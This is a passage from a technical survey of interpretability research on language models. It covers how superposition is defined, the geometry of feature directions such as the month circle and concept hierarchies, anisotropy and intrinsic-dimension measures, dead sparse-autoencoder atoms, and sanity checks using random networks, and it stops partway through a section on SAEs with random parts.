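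Researchers who work with manifolds have therefore changed what "superposition" means, and not all in the same way. For Modell, it means only that the representations of different concepts add. Bhalla and colleagues keep the idea of a shortage of space, but they count dimensions. If manifold $i$ needs a subspace of $k_i$ dimensions, there is superposition when

$$\sum_i k_i > d.$$

Their version doesn't need to settle whether a circle is one feature or seven, since it takes up two dimensions either way. It does require a list of manifolds and a cutoff for how much of a curve's variance to include. It also separates the claim that a layer represents more variables than it has dimensions from the claim that the variables' subspaces have to overlap. These claims coincide when every feature is a single direction. But a layer with 1,000 dimensions might represent 200 variables, each on a curve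 that needs six dimensions. The subspaces would need 1,200 dimensions in total, so they would have to overlap even though the layer has five times as many dimensions as variables.

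## Why do the positions of feature directions carry meaning?

If the days of the week are seven separate features, a shortage of dimensions might explain why their directions share a plane, but not why they lie in order, since any other order would need just as many dimensions. Jake Mendel based a general objection on cases like this in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

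### The argument from placement

Mendel begins with a test of understanding. Someone who understands an activation space should be able to describe it to a listener, in concepts they both understand, well enough for the listener to build another space that works the same way. He then imagines a researcher whose SAE makes no reconstruction errors and whose atoms all have clear meanings. Using superposition alone, the researcher would say something like this:

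1. The space contains these 100 million features, each with a short description in words.
2. The activation vector for any input is a weighted sum of the vectors of the features related to that input.
3. It doesn't matter where each vector points, as long as they are all nearly perpendicular.

Mendel denies that the positions are arbitrary. The weekdays lie in order around their circle. When a larger dictionary splits an atom into more specific ones, the directions of the new atoms reflect how their meanings are related. And when researchers draw atoms on a flat map with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, they find detailed groupings by meaning. If positions were arbitrary, the map should look random. A listener who followed the description would therefore build a space that held less information and was less useful to a model.

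The researcher could give the listener the whole dictionary, which specifies the position of every feature direction. Mendel calls this breaking the rules. The dictionary is a huge table of numbers that nobody understands, so it is no better an explanation than the network's weights, which would also let the listener rebuild the space.

The claim that a model could use the rebuilt space less well has the least support, because none of this evidence comes from moving the directions and measuring the effect. If the weekdays had seven perpendicular directions, a later layer could still learn a matrix that turns each day into the next. The line-break study described earlier supports the claim better, because Claude's attention heads compare two quantities by rotating one curve against another. The maps of atoms are weaker evidence than the weekday circle, because feature absorption in the SAE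 could cause some of the grouping.

Mendel considered three ways research might fill the gap. First, there may be no general theory, only separate explanations for individual shapes such as a circle or a tetrahedron, in which case a catalogue of common shapes would still be useful. Second, a theory of how features are arranged might supplement superposition. The closest thing he knew of was a tree of features built from the way atoms split, but it is hard to see how a tree could explain a circle. Third, a new theory might replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a by-product. He gave this substantial probability, partly because of a thought experiment about a space organised by meaning, in which clusters would appear without being the basic structure.

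### When overlap helps

A defender of the superposition hypothesis can reply that the positions reflect correlations between features. Mendel anticipates this reply, but he is unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as something a person understands. For 100 million features in a space of 10,000 dimensions, the table would also need about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries, one for each pair of features. That is 5,000 times the 10¹² numbers in the vectors it is meant to explain. So correlations make a good explanation only if a short rule generates them.

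Prieto and colleagues first asked whether correlations can produce the arrangement. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words such as prepositions. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words occurred as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress each list and restore it. The features are the words, so the experimenters know them in advance, but the correlations come from real text.

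In the usual picture of superposition, each direction has length one and interference is noise for the ReLU to remove. If the network shortens $v_i$, word $i$ contributes only $\lVert v_i\rVert^2 a_i$ to its own readout, but related words that tend to occur with it can supply the rest through interference. The earlier example of two features that always occur together is an extreme case, where half of each feature's readout comes from the other feature.

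This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If 10,000 features each have a direction of length one in a 1,000-dimensional space, their squared weights add up to 10,000. If the correlations confine the data to a 1,000-dimensional subspace, a perfect linear solution needs a total of only 1,000. Real text only approximates this, but weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes the network toward this arrangement.

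Prieto and colleagues found that the arrangement of feature directions depends on the number of dimensions. They gave a network 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference, as in the 2022 toy model. With 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

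On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words into clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle and "Christmas" pointed towards December. "December" therefore adds to the readout of "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that mentions every month does not produce a false "Christmas".

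The readout for "Beatles" depends heavily on context. When the word appears alone, the network hardly restores it. In real passages, the readout accounts for more than half of the variance, and other words improve it in 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles". One could object that the network is guessing the word from the other words in the passage instead of storing it. Such a guess helps restore the list, but it would fail in a passage that mentioned the Beatles unexpectedly.

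Atoms from a real language model show a similar connection between co-occurrence and direction. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped about 16,000 atoms from the middle of Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. The grouping didn't use the atoms' directions, but atoms in the same group also tended to have similar directions. One group consisted largely of atoms for code and mathematics. Two measures of the match exceeded random baselines by 954 and 74 standard deviations, which rules out chance but doesn't show that co-occurrence determines the directions precisely.

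Li and colleagues also looked for smaller structures, such as parallelograms in which the step from Austria to Vienna matches the step from Switzerland to Bern. Their first search among the atoms found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's activations for single words, where one of the main directions encoded word length, which can distort a parallelogram that includes a long word like "Switzerland". The parallelograms became much clearer after they projected out word length and similar distractions. But they did this with linear discriminant analysis, which chooses directions that separate labelled groups, so some of the improvement comes from the method itself. Li and colleagues did not explain why any of the structure forms.

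### A short rule for the months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the kind of short rule that the correlation reply needs. They studied word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector and learn only from how often words occur near one another. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. These models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the table

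$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

whose entries are positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict.

For words such as the months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between the two words, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. A simplified case with four seasons shows why this symmetry leads to a circle. Let the entry of $M$ be $a$ for a season with itself, $b$ for neighbouring seasons and $c$ for opposite ones. An eigenvector assigns a number to each season so that multiplying the list of numbers by $M$ only rescales it, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue.

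| Spring, summer, autumn, winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | $a + 2b + c$ |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | $a - c$ |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | $a - c$ |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | $a - 2b + c$ |

The first list does not distinguish the seasons. The second and third, used as coordinates, put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. These two lists have a larger eigenvalue than the alternating one whenever neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones ($b > c$).

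The twelve months also have patterns that go round the circle two or more times, which produce the ripples other researchers had noticed. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval between months. In that case, the pattern that goes round $n$ times has variance proportional to $1/(1 + \pi^2\sigma^2n^2)$, where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls, so the simple circle has the most variance. The same approach explains why historical years form an open curve and places form a map, and its predictions match the geometry inside large language models well.

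This largely passes Mendel's test for the months. They form 66 pairs, but someone who knows the rule and $\sigma$ could reconstruct their arrangement without a table of correlations.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words preserve the circle, because "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. A month's position therefore depends on its relations to the whole vocabulary, and a table for the twelve months alone would leave out most of those relations.

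Karkada and colleagues derived the theory for models that give each word one fixed vector. In a language model, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the context shows which one is meant, the circle becomes more regular in later layers, which the theory doesn't cover. They also cite the line-break study as an example of a rippled curve, but word co-occurrence cannot directly explain that curve because the number of characters in a line is not a word in the text.

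### Are hierarchies built into the angles?

"Mammal" and "bird" are both kinds of animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that this should fix some of the angles between their directions. Adding the vector for "animal" to an activation vector should make the model more likely to mention an animal, without changing whether it prefers mammals to birds. From this requirement they prove that

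$$v_{\text{animal}} \perp v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}.$$

For example, "animal" could be $(1, 0, 0)$, "mammal" $(1, 1, 0)$ and "bird" $(1, 0, 1)$. The last two have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain "animal", and separating them further would not help the network even if it had spare dimensions.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They took the model's output vectors, one per token, and whitened them (rescaled the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction). They found the predicted right angles. In one example, the vector from "plant" to "animal" shifted the relative probability of plant and animal words by 5.1 on a logarithmic scale, but that of mammals and reptiles by only −0.06 on average. This test is not fully independent, because at the output layer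 the shift follows from the vectors themselves.

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeated the analysis on cases where it should have failed. Words for joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. So did made-up categories of unrelated objects, and random vectors gave similar pictures. The proposed reason is that whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles. Suppose that the vectors for tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ have length one and are exactly perpendicular, and someone invents a category "blegg" for all three and a subcategory "lant" for $a$ alone. With the scaling Park and colleagues use, "blegg" is the average of the three vectors, and

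$$\langle v_{\text{blegg}},\, v_{\text{lant}} - v_{\text{blegg}}\rangle = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The objection is right about the pictures, but one of Park and colleagues' controls answers part of it. They estimated each category's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so a subcategory's words no longer all counted towards its parent's estimate. The right angles remained for the real vectors but disappeared for shuffled ones. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds also had similar real vectors, and shuffling removed this similarity.

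Even if the angles are real, the model may have no special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet. In their fit, the co-occurrence measure falls by about 71% with each step through the tree. They proved that, for a regular tree, the most important pattern separating the branches is the broadest division, such as plants from animals, followed by finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. Vectors built only from the fitted rule also passed the 70% test, with angles close to but not exactly 90 degrees.

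Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their results support a weaker claim, that co-occurrence is enough to produce it. Park and colleagues' method also applies only to the output layer and to single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study to intermediate layers and to longer names such as "Babe Ruth".

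### Is overlap just a result of crowding?

The two explanations of the month circle differ on whether it depends on a shortage of dimensions. It does in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, where adding dimensions made the months perpendicular while the less frequent Roman numerals were still in order. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the circle remains even with as many dimensions as words. The difference comes from the training objectives. Prieto's networks have to tell words apart, which is easiest when their directions are perpendicular. Word2vec has to reproduce how often words occur together, which it could not do accurately if the months were perpendicular.

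Treating words from similar contexts similarly helps a language model predict the next token, whatever its width. This suggests that some feature directions would overlap even if the model had enough dimensions to make them all orthogonal. One could test this by training models of increasing width on the same text and checking whether the directions for the months of the year overlap less as width grows.

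Correlations can't explain every arrangement, though. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so the data contained no correlations between particular cities that could have produced a map. The network learned a map anyway because the task requires one, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. In language models it will often be hard to tell whether correlations or the task produced an arrangement. Weekdays, for example, both co-occur in a cycle and take part in calendar arithmetic.

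These results rule out treating all overlap as mere noise. They don't challenge the claims that features outnumber dimensions and that their vectors add, so a theory of co-occurrence can supplement superposition for word clusters and taxonomies, much as Mendel hoped. Months and cities require a larger change to the theory. The positions of the months depend on a single variable, the time of year, which is missing from a list of twelve features that happen to overlap.

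## Do activations that fill few dimensions count against superposition?

Superposition is usually explained by a shortage of dimensions, but some measurements cast doubt on that shortage. Researchers have estimated that the activation vectors in language models with 4,096-dimensional layers have a dimension of only about ten. A network that left almost all of its dimensions unused would not need to squeeze its features together. Other measurements suggest that activation vectors all point in roughly the same direction, which makes it seem risky to assume that feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

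Before judging either objection, we need to separate three quantities that people describe in similar words.

### Linear dimension, intrinsic dimension and anisotropy

Linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary. Counting every direction with any variation at all would nearly always give $d$, so researchers weight the directions by their variance. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along the directions that principal component analysis returns, the participation ratio is

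$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is $d$ when all $d$ variances are equal. With one variance of 100 and ninety-nine of 1, it is $199^2/10{,}099$, or about 3.9, even though the vectors vary in all 100 dimensions.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use a gentler measure called the effective rank. It replaces the variances with standard deviations and takes the exponential of their entropy:

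$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Bigr), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

For the same 100 variances, the effective rank is about 88. So calling a layer "low-dimensional" means little unless we know which formula was used.

Intrinsic dimension, $D$, counts only the coordinates needed locally, so it is one for the weekday circle. The most common way to estimate it uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, as Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) explain in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. Let $\rho_i$ be the second distance divided by the first. If the points near point $i$ are evenly spread, then

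$$P(\rho_i > t) = t^{-D}, \qquad \hat{D} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \rho_i},$$

where the second formula is the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% farther away, so small errors in the distances matter much more.

Anisotropy is the tendency of activation vectors to point in similar directions. The usual measure is the mean cosine similarity between the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two randomly chosen tokens:

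$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}\right].$$

Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared offset of squared length 9 and independent noise of squared length 1. In high dimensions, the noise in one vector is almost perpendicular to the offset and to the noise in other vectors, so the mean cosine between two vectors is about $9/(9+1) = 0.9$.

The three measures can disagree completely:

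| Activation vectors | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaussian, with one variance of 100 and ninety-nine of 1 | 3.9 | 100 | 0 |
| The offset above, with its noise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Sums of 20 out of 10,000 features, with random directions in 1,000 dimensions | about 910 | at most 20 | about 0 |

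### What sparse superposition predicts

The last row is superposition in its simplest form. Once we know which 20 features are active, only their strengths can vary, so the possible activation vectors form a flat piece with at most 20 dimensions. There are about $4 \times 10^{61}$ ways to choose the 20 features, each giving a different piece, and together the pieces span all 1,000 dimensions. In general, if at most $k$ features are active at once and each contributes one number, the intrinsic dimension is at most $k$, however many features the network has.

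Sparse superposition therefore predicts a low intrinsic dimension, so finding one can't count against the hypothesis. It doesn't count in favour of it either, since a network with only 20 features would satisfy the same bound.

Linear dimension is a different matter. If $m$ features are independent, vary equally and have random directions, then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{d},$$

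which gives the 910 in the table. A crowded layer should thus vary in nearly all its dimensions. If the activation vectors in a layer of 1,000 dimensions all lay in a subspace of 100, the layer might still represent more than 100 features, but a shortage of space would not explain why it had left the other 900 dimensions empty. Correlations between features would be a better explanation. (A low participation ratio alone is weaker evidence, because one feature with a very large variance is enough to produce it.)

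### Do activation vectors lie in a narrow cone?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in three early language models. In GPT-2, the mean cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words before making comparisons.

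Very few coordinates were responsible. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can calculate each coordinate's contribution. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for four models with 768 dimensions. In two layers of the model XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the mean cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

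These coordinates also determined which words looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three from GPT-2's final layer, the remaining coordinates gave cos
similarities that explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. But setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions. In all four models, these coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text. The narrow cone therefore comes mostly from a few coordinates and is little evidence about how the model uses the other dimensions.

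We also can't learn much about feature directions from anisotropy, because it measures the angles between whole activation vectors. Suppose each vector is the offset from the earlier example plus one feature of strength 1, and the feature directions are all orthogonal to one another and to the offset. Two vectors with different active features still have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If the feature directions overlap with an offset $\mu$, reading feature $i$ adds $\langle v_i, \mu\rangle$ to the result. This term is the same on every input, so a bias can subtract it.

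A coordinate that *varies* a lot is more of a problem. If its standard deviation is 10, another feature that overlaps with it by 0.03 gets a false signal of about 0.3 in its readout. The network can avoid this by keeping its other features perpendicular to that coordinate, which uses up only one dimension.

Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. One explanation is that training keeps pushing the output vectors of rare words in the same direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that process characters, speech or images. The character models were also strongly anisotropic, and every layer of every speech model had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2, so rare words can't be the whole explanation.

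Godey and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible. An attention head can focus sharply on a few tokens only if some of its query and key vectors have large inner products, and a shared drift in these vectors makes large products easier to reach. When they added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention became sharper. In checkpoints from the training of BERT models, the average queries and keys came to point in similar or opposite directions as attention sharpened.

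Many transformers develop anisotropy, but calling it "inherent" still seems too strong. Godey and colleagues themselves found that one vision transformer was nearly isotropic and another had low anisotropy in every layer. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), Machina and Mercer identified the larger Pythia language models as further exceptions.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, instead look for the cause in training. They extracted a few dominant directions from a model's activations at various stages of training and found that the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, were unusually large along these directions. This suggests that training keeps strengthening directions that are already prominent. None of these explanations requires the number of features to be small.

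### What do estimates of intrinsic dimension measure?

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, is one source of the figure of about ten. They gave five language models 20-token passages and recorded the last token's activation vector at each layer. Their estimator generalises the one above by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 16th and 32nd. In all five models, the estimated dimension rose to a peak, usually in the first half of the network, and then fell. It stayed low across all layers when the words in the text were shuffled.

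Valeriani and colleagues had found a similar peak in transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimated dimension reached about 20, 25 and 32, then dropped to between 5 and 7. They concluded that the most meaningful representations come after the peak, where the dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues disagree about language models, because in their tests the layers at the peak were the first to do well at tasks involving grammar and meaning.

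Both interpretations assume that the estimates track the true dimension, at least in relative terms. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that they do not. Almost every layer is a Lipschitz function, meaning it can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can fold or flatten a surface, but it cannot add dimensions. The true intrinsic dimension should therefore never rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates do rise. The paper also shows that common estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high.

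Their theorem applies most directly to networks in which each layer's vector depends only on the previous layer's vector. In a transformer, the last token's vector also receives information from other tokens, so the dimension of the last-token vectors could rise from one layer to the next without contradicting the theorem. The usual interpretation still fails, because there are only finitely many 20-token passages. Their activation vectors are therefore isolated points, and the true dimension is zero at every layer. An estimate of ten can only describe how a sample of these points is arranged at some larger scale.

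The choice of scale can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) found that nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B. But the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

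They attribute this to which neighbours the estimator uses. Vectors for the same word tend to form a cluster. Suppose a sample of 10,000 vectors contains 100 nouns with 100 examples each, and the estimator compares a point's $k/2$-th and $k$-th nearest neighbours.

| $k$ | Neighbours compared | What the estimate reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32nd and 64th, usually both the same noun | How one noun varies with its context |
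| 128 | 64th and 128th, of which the second must be a different noun | A mixture |
| 256 | 128th and 256th, both necessarily different nouns | How different nouns are arranged |

In general, the change begins when $k$ equals the number of examples per word. Osman and colleagues confirmed this for values of $k$ from 16 to 512 without fitting any parameters. (The clusters are clearest in the early and middle layers. Near the output, same-word neighbours become much less common when the sample contains many different words.)

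The same difficulty affects the prediction that intrinsic dimension is at most $k$, the number of active features. With 20 of 10,000 features active at random, two samples share 0.04 features on average. Even among 10,000 other samples, only about seven would share two or more features with a given one. A point's nearest neighbours will therefore almost always lie on other flat pieces, so the estimate can exceed 20. Features in real text are correlated, so neighbours will share more of them, but they may not share all of them.

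An estimate of ten doesn't mean that a language model has ten active features, let alone ten features in total. If 50 features were active and their strengths varied independently, each piece would have a true dimension of 50. A lower estimate might mean that fewer features were active or that their strengths depended on one another. It might also come from the estimator's bias or the choice of texts.

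### Which layers leave dimensions unused?

Linear dimension is the better test. Wang and colleagues measured it on 10 million activation vectors from each part of the network they studied, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same pattern in several other model families. They also rebuilt the activations using only their strongest directions and checked how many directions the model needed to predict text almost as well as before.

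| Activations | Effective rank, as a share of all dimensions | Share of dimensions needed to recover 99% of the lost performance |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention layer | about 60% | 39.1% |
| Output of an MLP layer (a layer of neurons) | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

The effective rank alone would not answer the objection, since the example with a participation ratio of 3.9 also scores 88% on it. The performance test is more convincing because it shows that the model needs even the weaker directions. For the models Wang and colleagues tested, the objection from unused dimensions therefore fails in the residual stream, where researchers often look for features.

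Attention outputs fill fewer dimensions, although 39% of 4,096 is still about 1,600. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the compression to the matrix that combines the attention heads, because it shrinks some directions. The dimensions of the heads' outputs add up to exactly the width of the layer, so any overlap between those outputs leaves some directions unfilled.

I don't think this counts much against superposition. The attention layer adds its output to the residual stream, where other layers can use the directions it doesn't write to. Confining features to a smaller subspace also makes overlap harder to avoid. For 100,000 directions, the Welch lower bound on the largest overlap rises from 0.031 in 1,000 dimensions to 0.041 in 600. The result does undermine the assumption that features spread evenly through all the available space.

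### Dead atoms

That assumption matters for SAEs because training normally starts with atoms pointing in random directions. If the activation vectors occupy only part of the space, some atoms initially have little to respond to and may never become active, in which case researchers call them dead. Among the published Llama 3.1 8B SAEs that Wang and colleagues examined, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank tended to have more dead atoms. When they trained an SAE with about a million atoms on attention outputs, 87% died. Starting the atoms inside the subspace where the activations vary most, and using an optimiser suited to sparse updates, reduced this to less than 1%.

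A large offset can kill atoms too. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the input to an atom's ReLU at the start of training into a constant part and a varying part:

$$\langle w, x\rangle = \langle w, \mu\rangle + \langle w, x - \mu\rangle,$$

where $w$ contains the atom's encoder weights and $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. An atom whose weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets a constant +10 and responds to everything. One with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and responds to nothing.

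Simon and colleagues measure the offset by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. If 100,000 samples are used to check whether an atom is dead, and the varying part is roughly Gaussian, the proportion that start out dead because of the ReLU is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The earlier offset of squared length 9 with noise of squared length 1 has $\gamma = 3$, so about 8% of atoms would start dead. For an SAE that keeps only the 64 most active of 8,192 atoms on each input, a similar formula gives about 84%, because atoms aligned with the offset win nearly every time.

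Across 454 combinations of models and layers, $\gamma$ predicted the initial share of dead atoms well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the ReLU and 0.89 for the competition between atoms. The worst cases were protein and image models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead atoms for every language model they tested, so this problem does not explain away SAE results on language models in general.

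Dead atoms complicate attempts to count features. A dictionary of 32,000 atoms with 70% dead has at most 9,600 in use. If enlarging a dictionary stops improving the reconstruction, the SAE may appear to have found all the features when in fact the new atoms have died.

### What centring and rescaling change

Subtracting the mean activation vector removes a shared offset. In AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, this reduced the proportion of SAE atoms that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. In the protein language model ESM3, an SAE trained on centred activations recovered more biological concepts than one with four times as many atoms trained on uncentred activations. Centring doesn't change the distances between activation vectors, the variances or the feature directions. It can therefore bring the mean cosine close to zero without affecting the participation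 ratio, the intrinsic dimension or the amount of overlap between features.

Centring cannot help when a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still controlled the cosines after the mean was subtracted. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, made cosines match human judgements of word similarity better in nearly all layers. Simon and colleagues found a few layers where atoms died even after centring, because most of the variance lay in a few directions. Whitening the activations, so that they vary equally in every direction, solved this.

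But standardising and whitening change the coordinates, so they alter the angles between feature directions. If the original coordinates line up with the principal directions, standardising the example with one variance of 100 and ninety-nine of 1 raises its participation ratio from 3.9 to 100. Whitening makes the ratio equal to the number of dimensions with any variance at all, however small. Whitening can help an SAE train, but finding out whether a layer leaves dimensions unused requires measuring the activations before whitening them.

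## Would a sparse dictionary find features where there are none?

Researchers have often inferred superposition from the fact that SAEs find interpretable atoms. But this supports the hypothesis only if SAEs would probably have failed to find them had it been false. If SAEs also return interpretable atoms for networks that have learned nothing, the atoms alone are weak evidence of what a trained model has learned.

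One control replaces the trained network with a random one to test whether the atoms depend on what the network has learned. Another keeps the trained network but fixes part of the SAE at random values to test whether good scores depend on what the SAE has learned.

### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of them. For the first version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. The third was the model before training. They also fed the trained model noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

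For 100 atoms from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the atom. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the atom. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise were near chance. Measures of reconstruction also often failed to distinguish trained from random networks.

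The difference in interpretability was clearer in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs have more specific atoms, which are easier to explain. They used 64 atoms per dimension, so their dictionaries grew from 32,768 atoms for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest.

One measure did separate the networks. For each atom, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated the entropy

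$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the atom's total activation that falls on token $t$. An atom that responds only to the token "Tuesday" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, the average rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low, so their atoms mostly stood for one token or a few. (High entropy doesn't prove that an atom is abstract, because the atoms for pure noise also had high entropy.)

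Earlier controls had produced results more favorable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas most words and topics are rare in text.

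### How structure in text survives random weights

A random network still gives each token a fixed vector. Tens of thousands of tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions, and only one token occurs at each position. The input to the first layer is therefore a very sparse code with overlapping directions before the network has learned anything.

Random layers can preserve this structure. Multiplying an activation vector by a matrix gives the features new directions but doesn't change their values, as in the changes of coordinates discussed earlier. Heap and colleagues also tested a nonlinear case, with three sparse features in a plane and a random two-layer ReLU network. The output still had a visible arm for each feature, with fewer points between the arms than before.

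Heap and colleagues also gave random networks Gaussian inputs with no sparse features. SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs contained sparse features. Random layers may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve the sparsity already in the text. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know which effect matters more in random transformers.

An atom can thus describe a regularity in the text that shows up in the activations (a feature of the data) without describing a variable that the model's computation uses (a feature of the model). The definition of superposition also leaves unclear whether a network has to use the features it represents. A random transformer's token vectors overlap, outnumber its dimensions and are easy to decode when only one is present. If that is enough for superposition, then superposition requires no learning. Otherwise,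 "represents" has to mean that the network does something with the feature, and training an SAE can't establish that.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and restricted the SAEs instead. They trained three kinds:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the atoms are random vectors that never change. The SAE learns only when to activate them.
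- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each atom may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each atom responds to. The SAE learns the atoms' directions and the thresholds at which they activate.

The table gives results for one SAE design in the middle of Gemma, with 73,728 atoms, about 160 of them active at a time. A probe predicts a concept, such as a profession, from the single best atom or the best five, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

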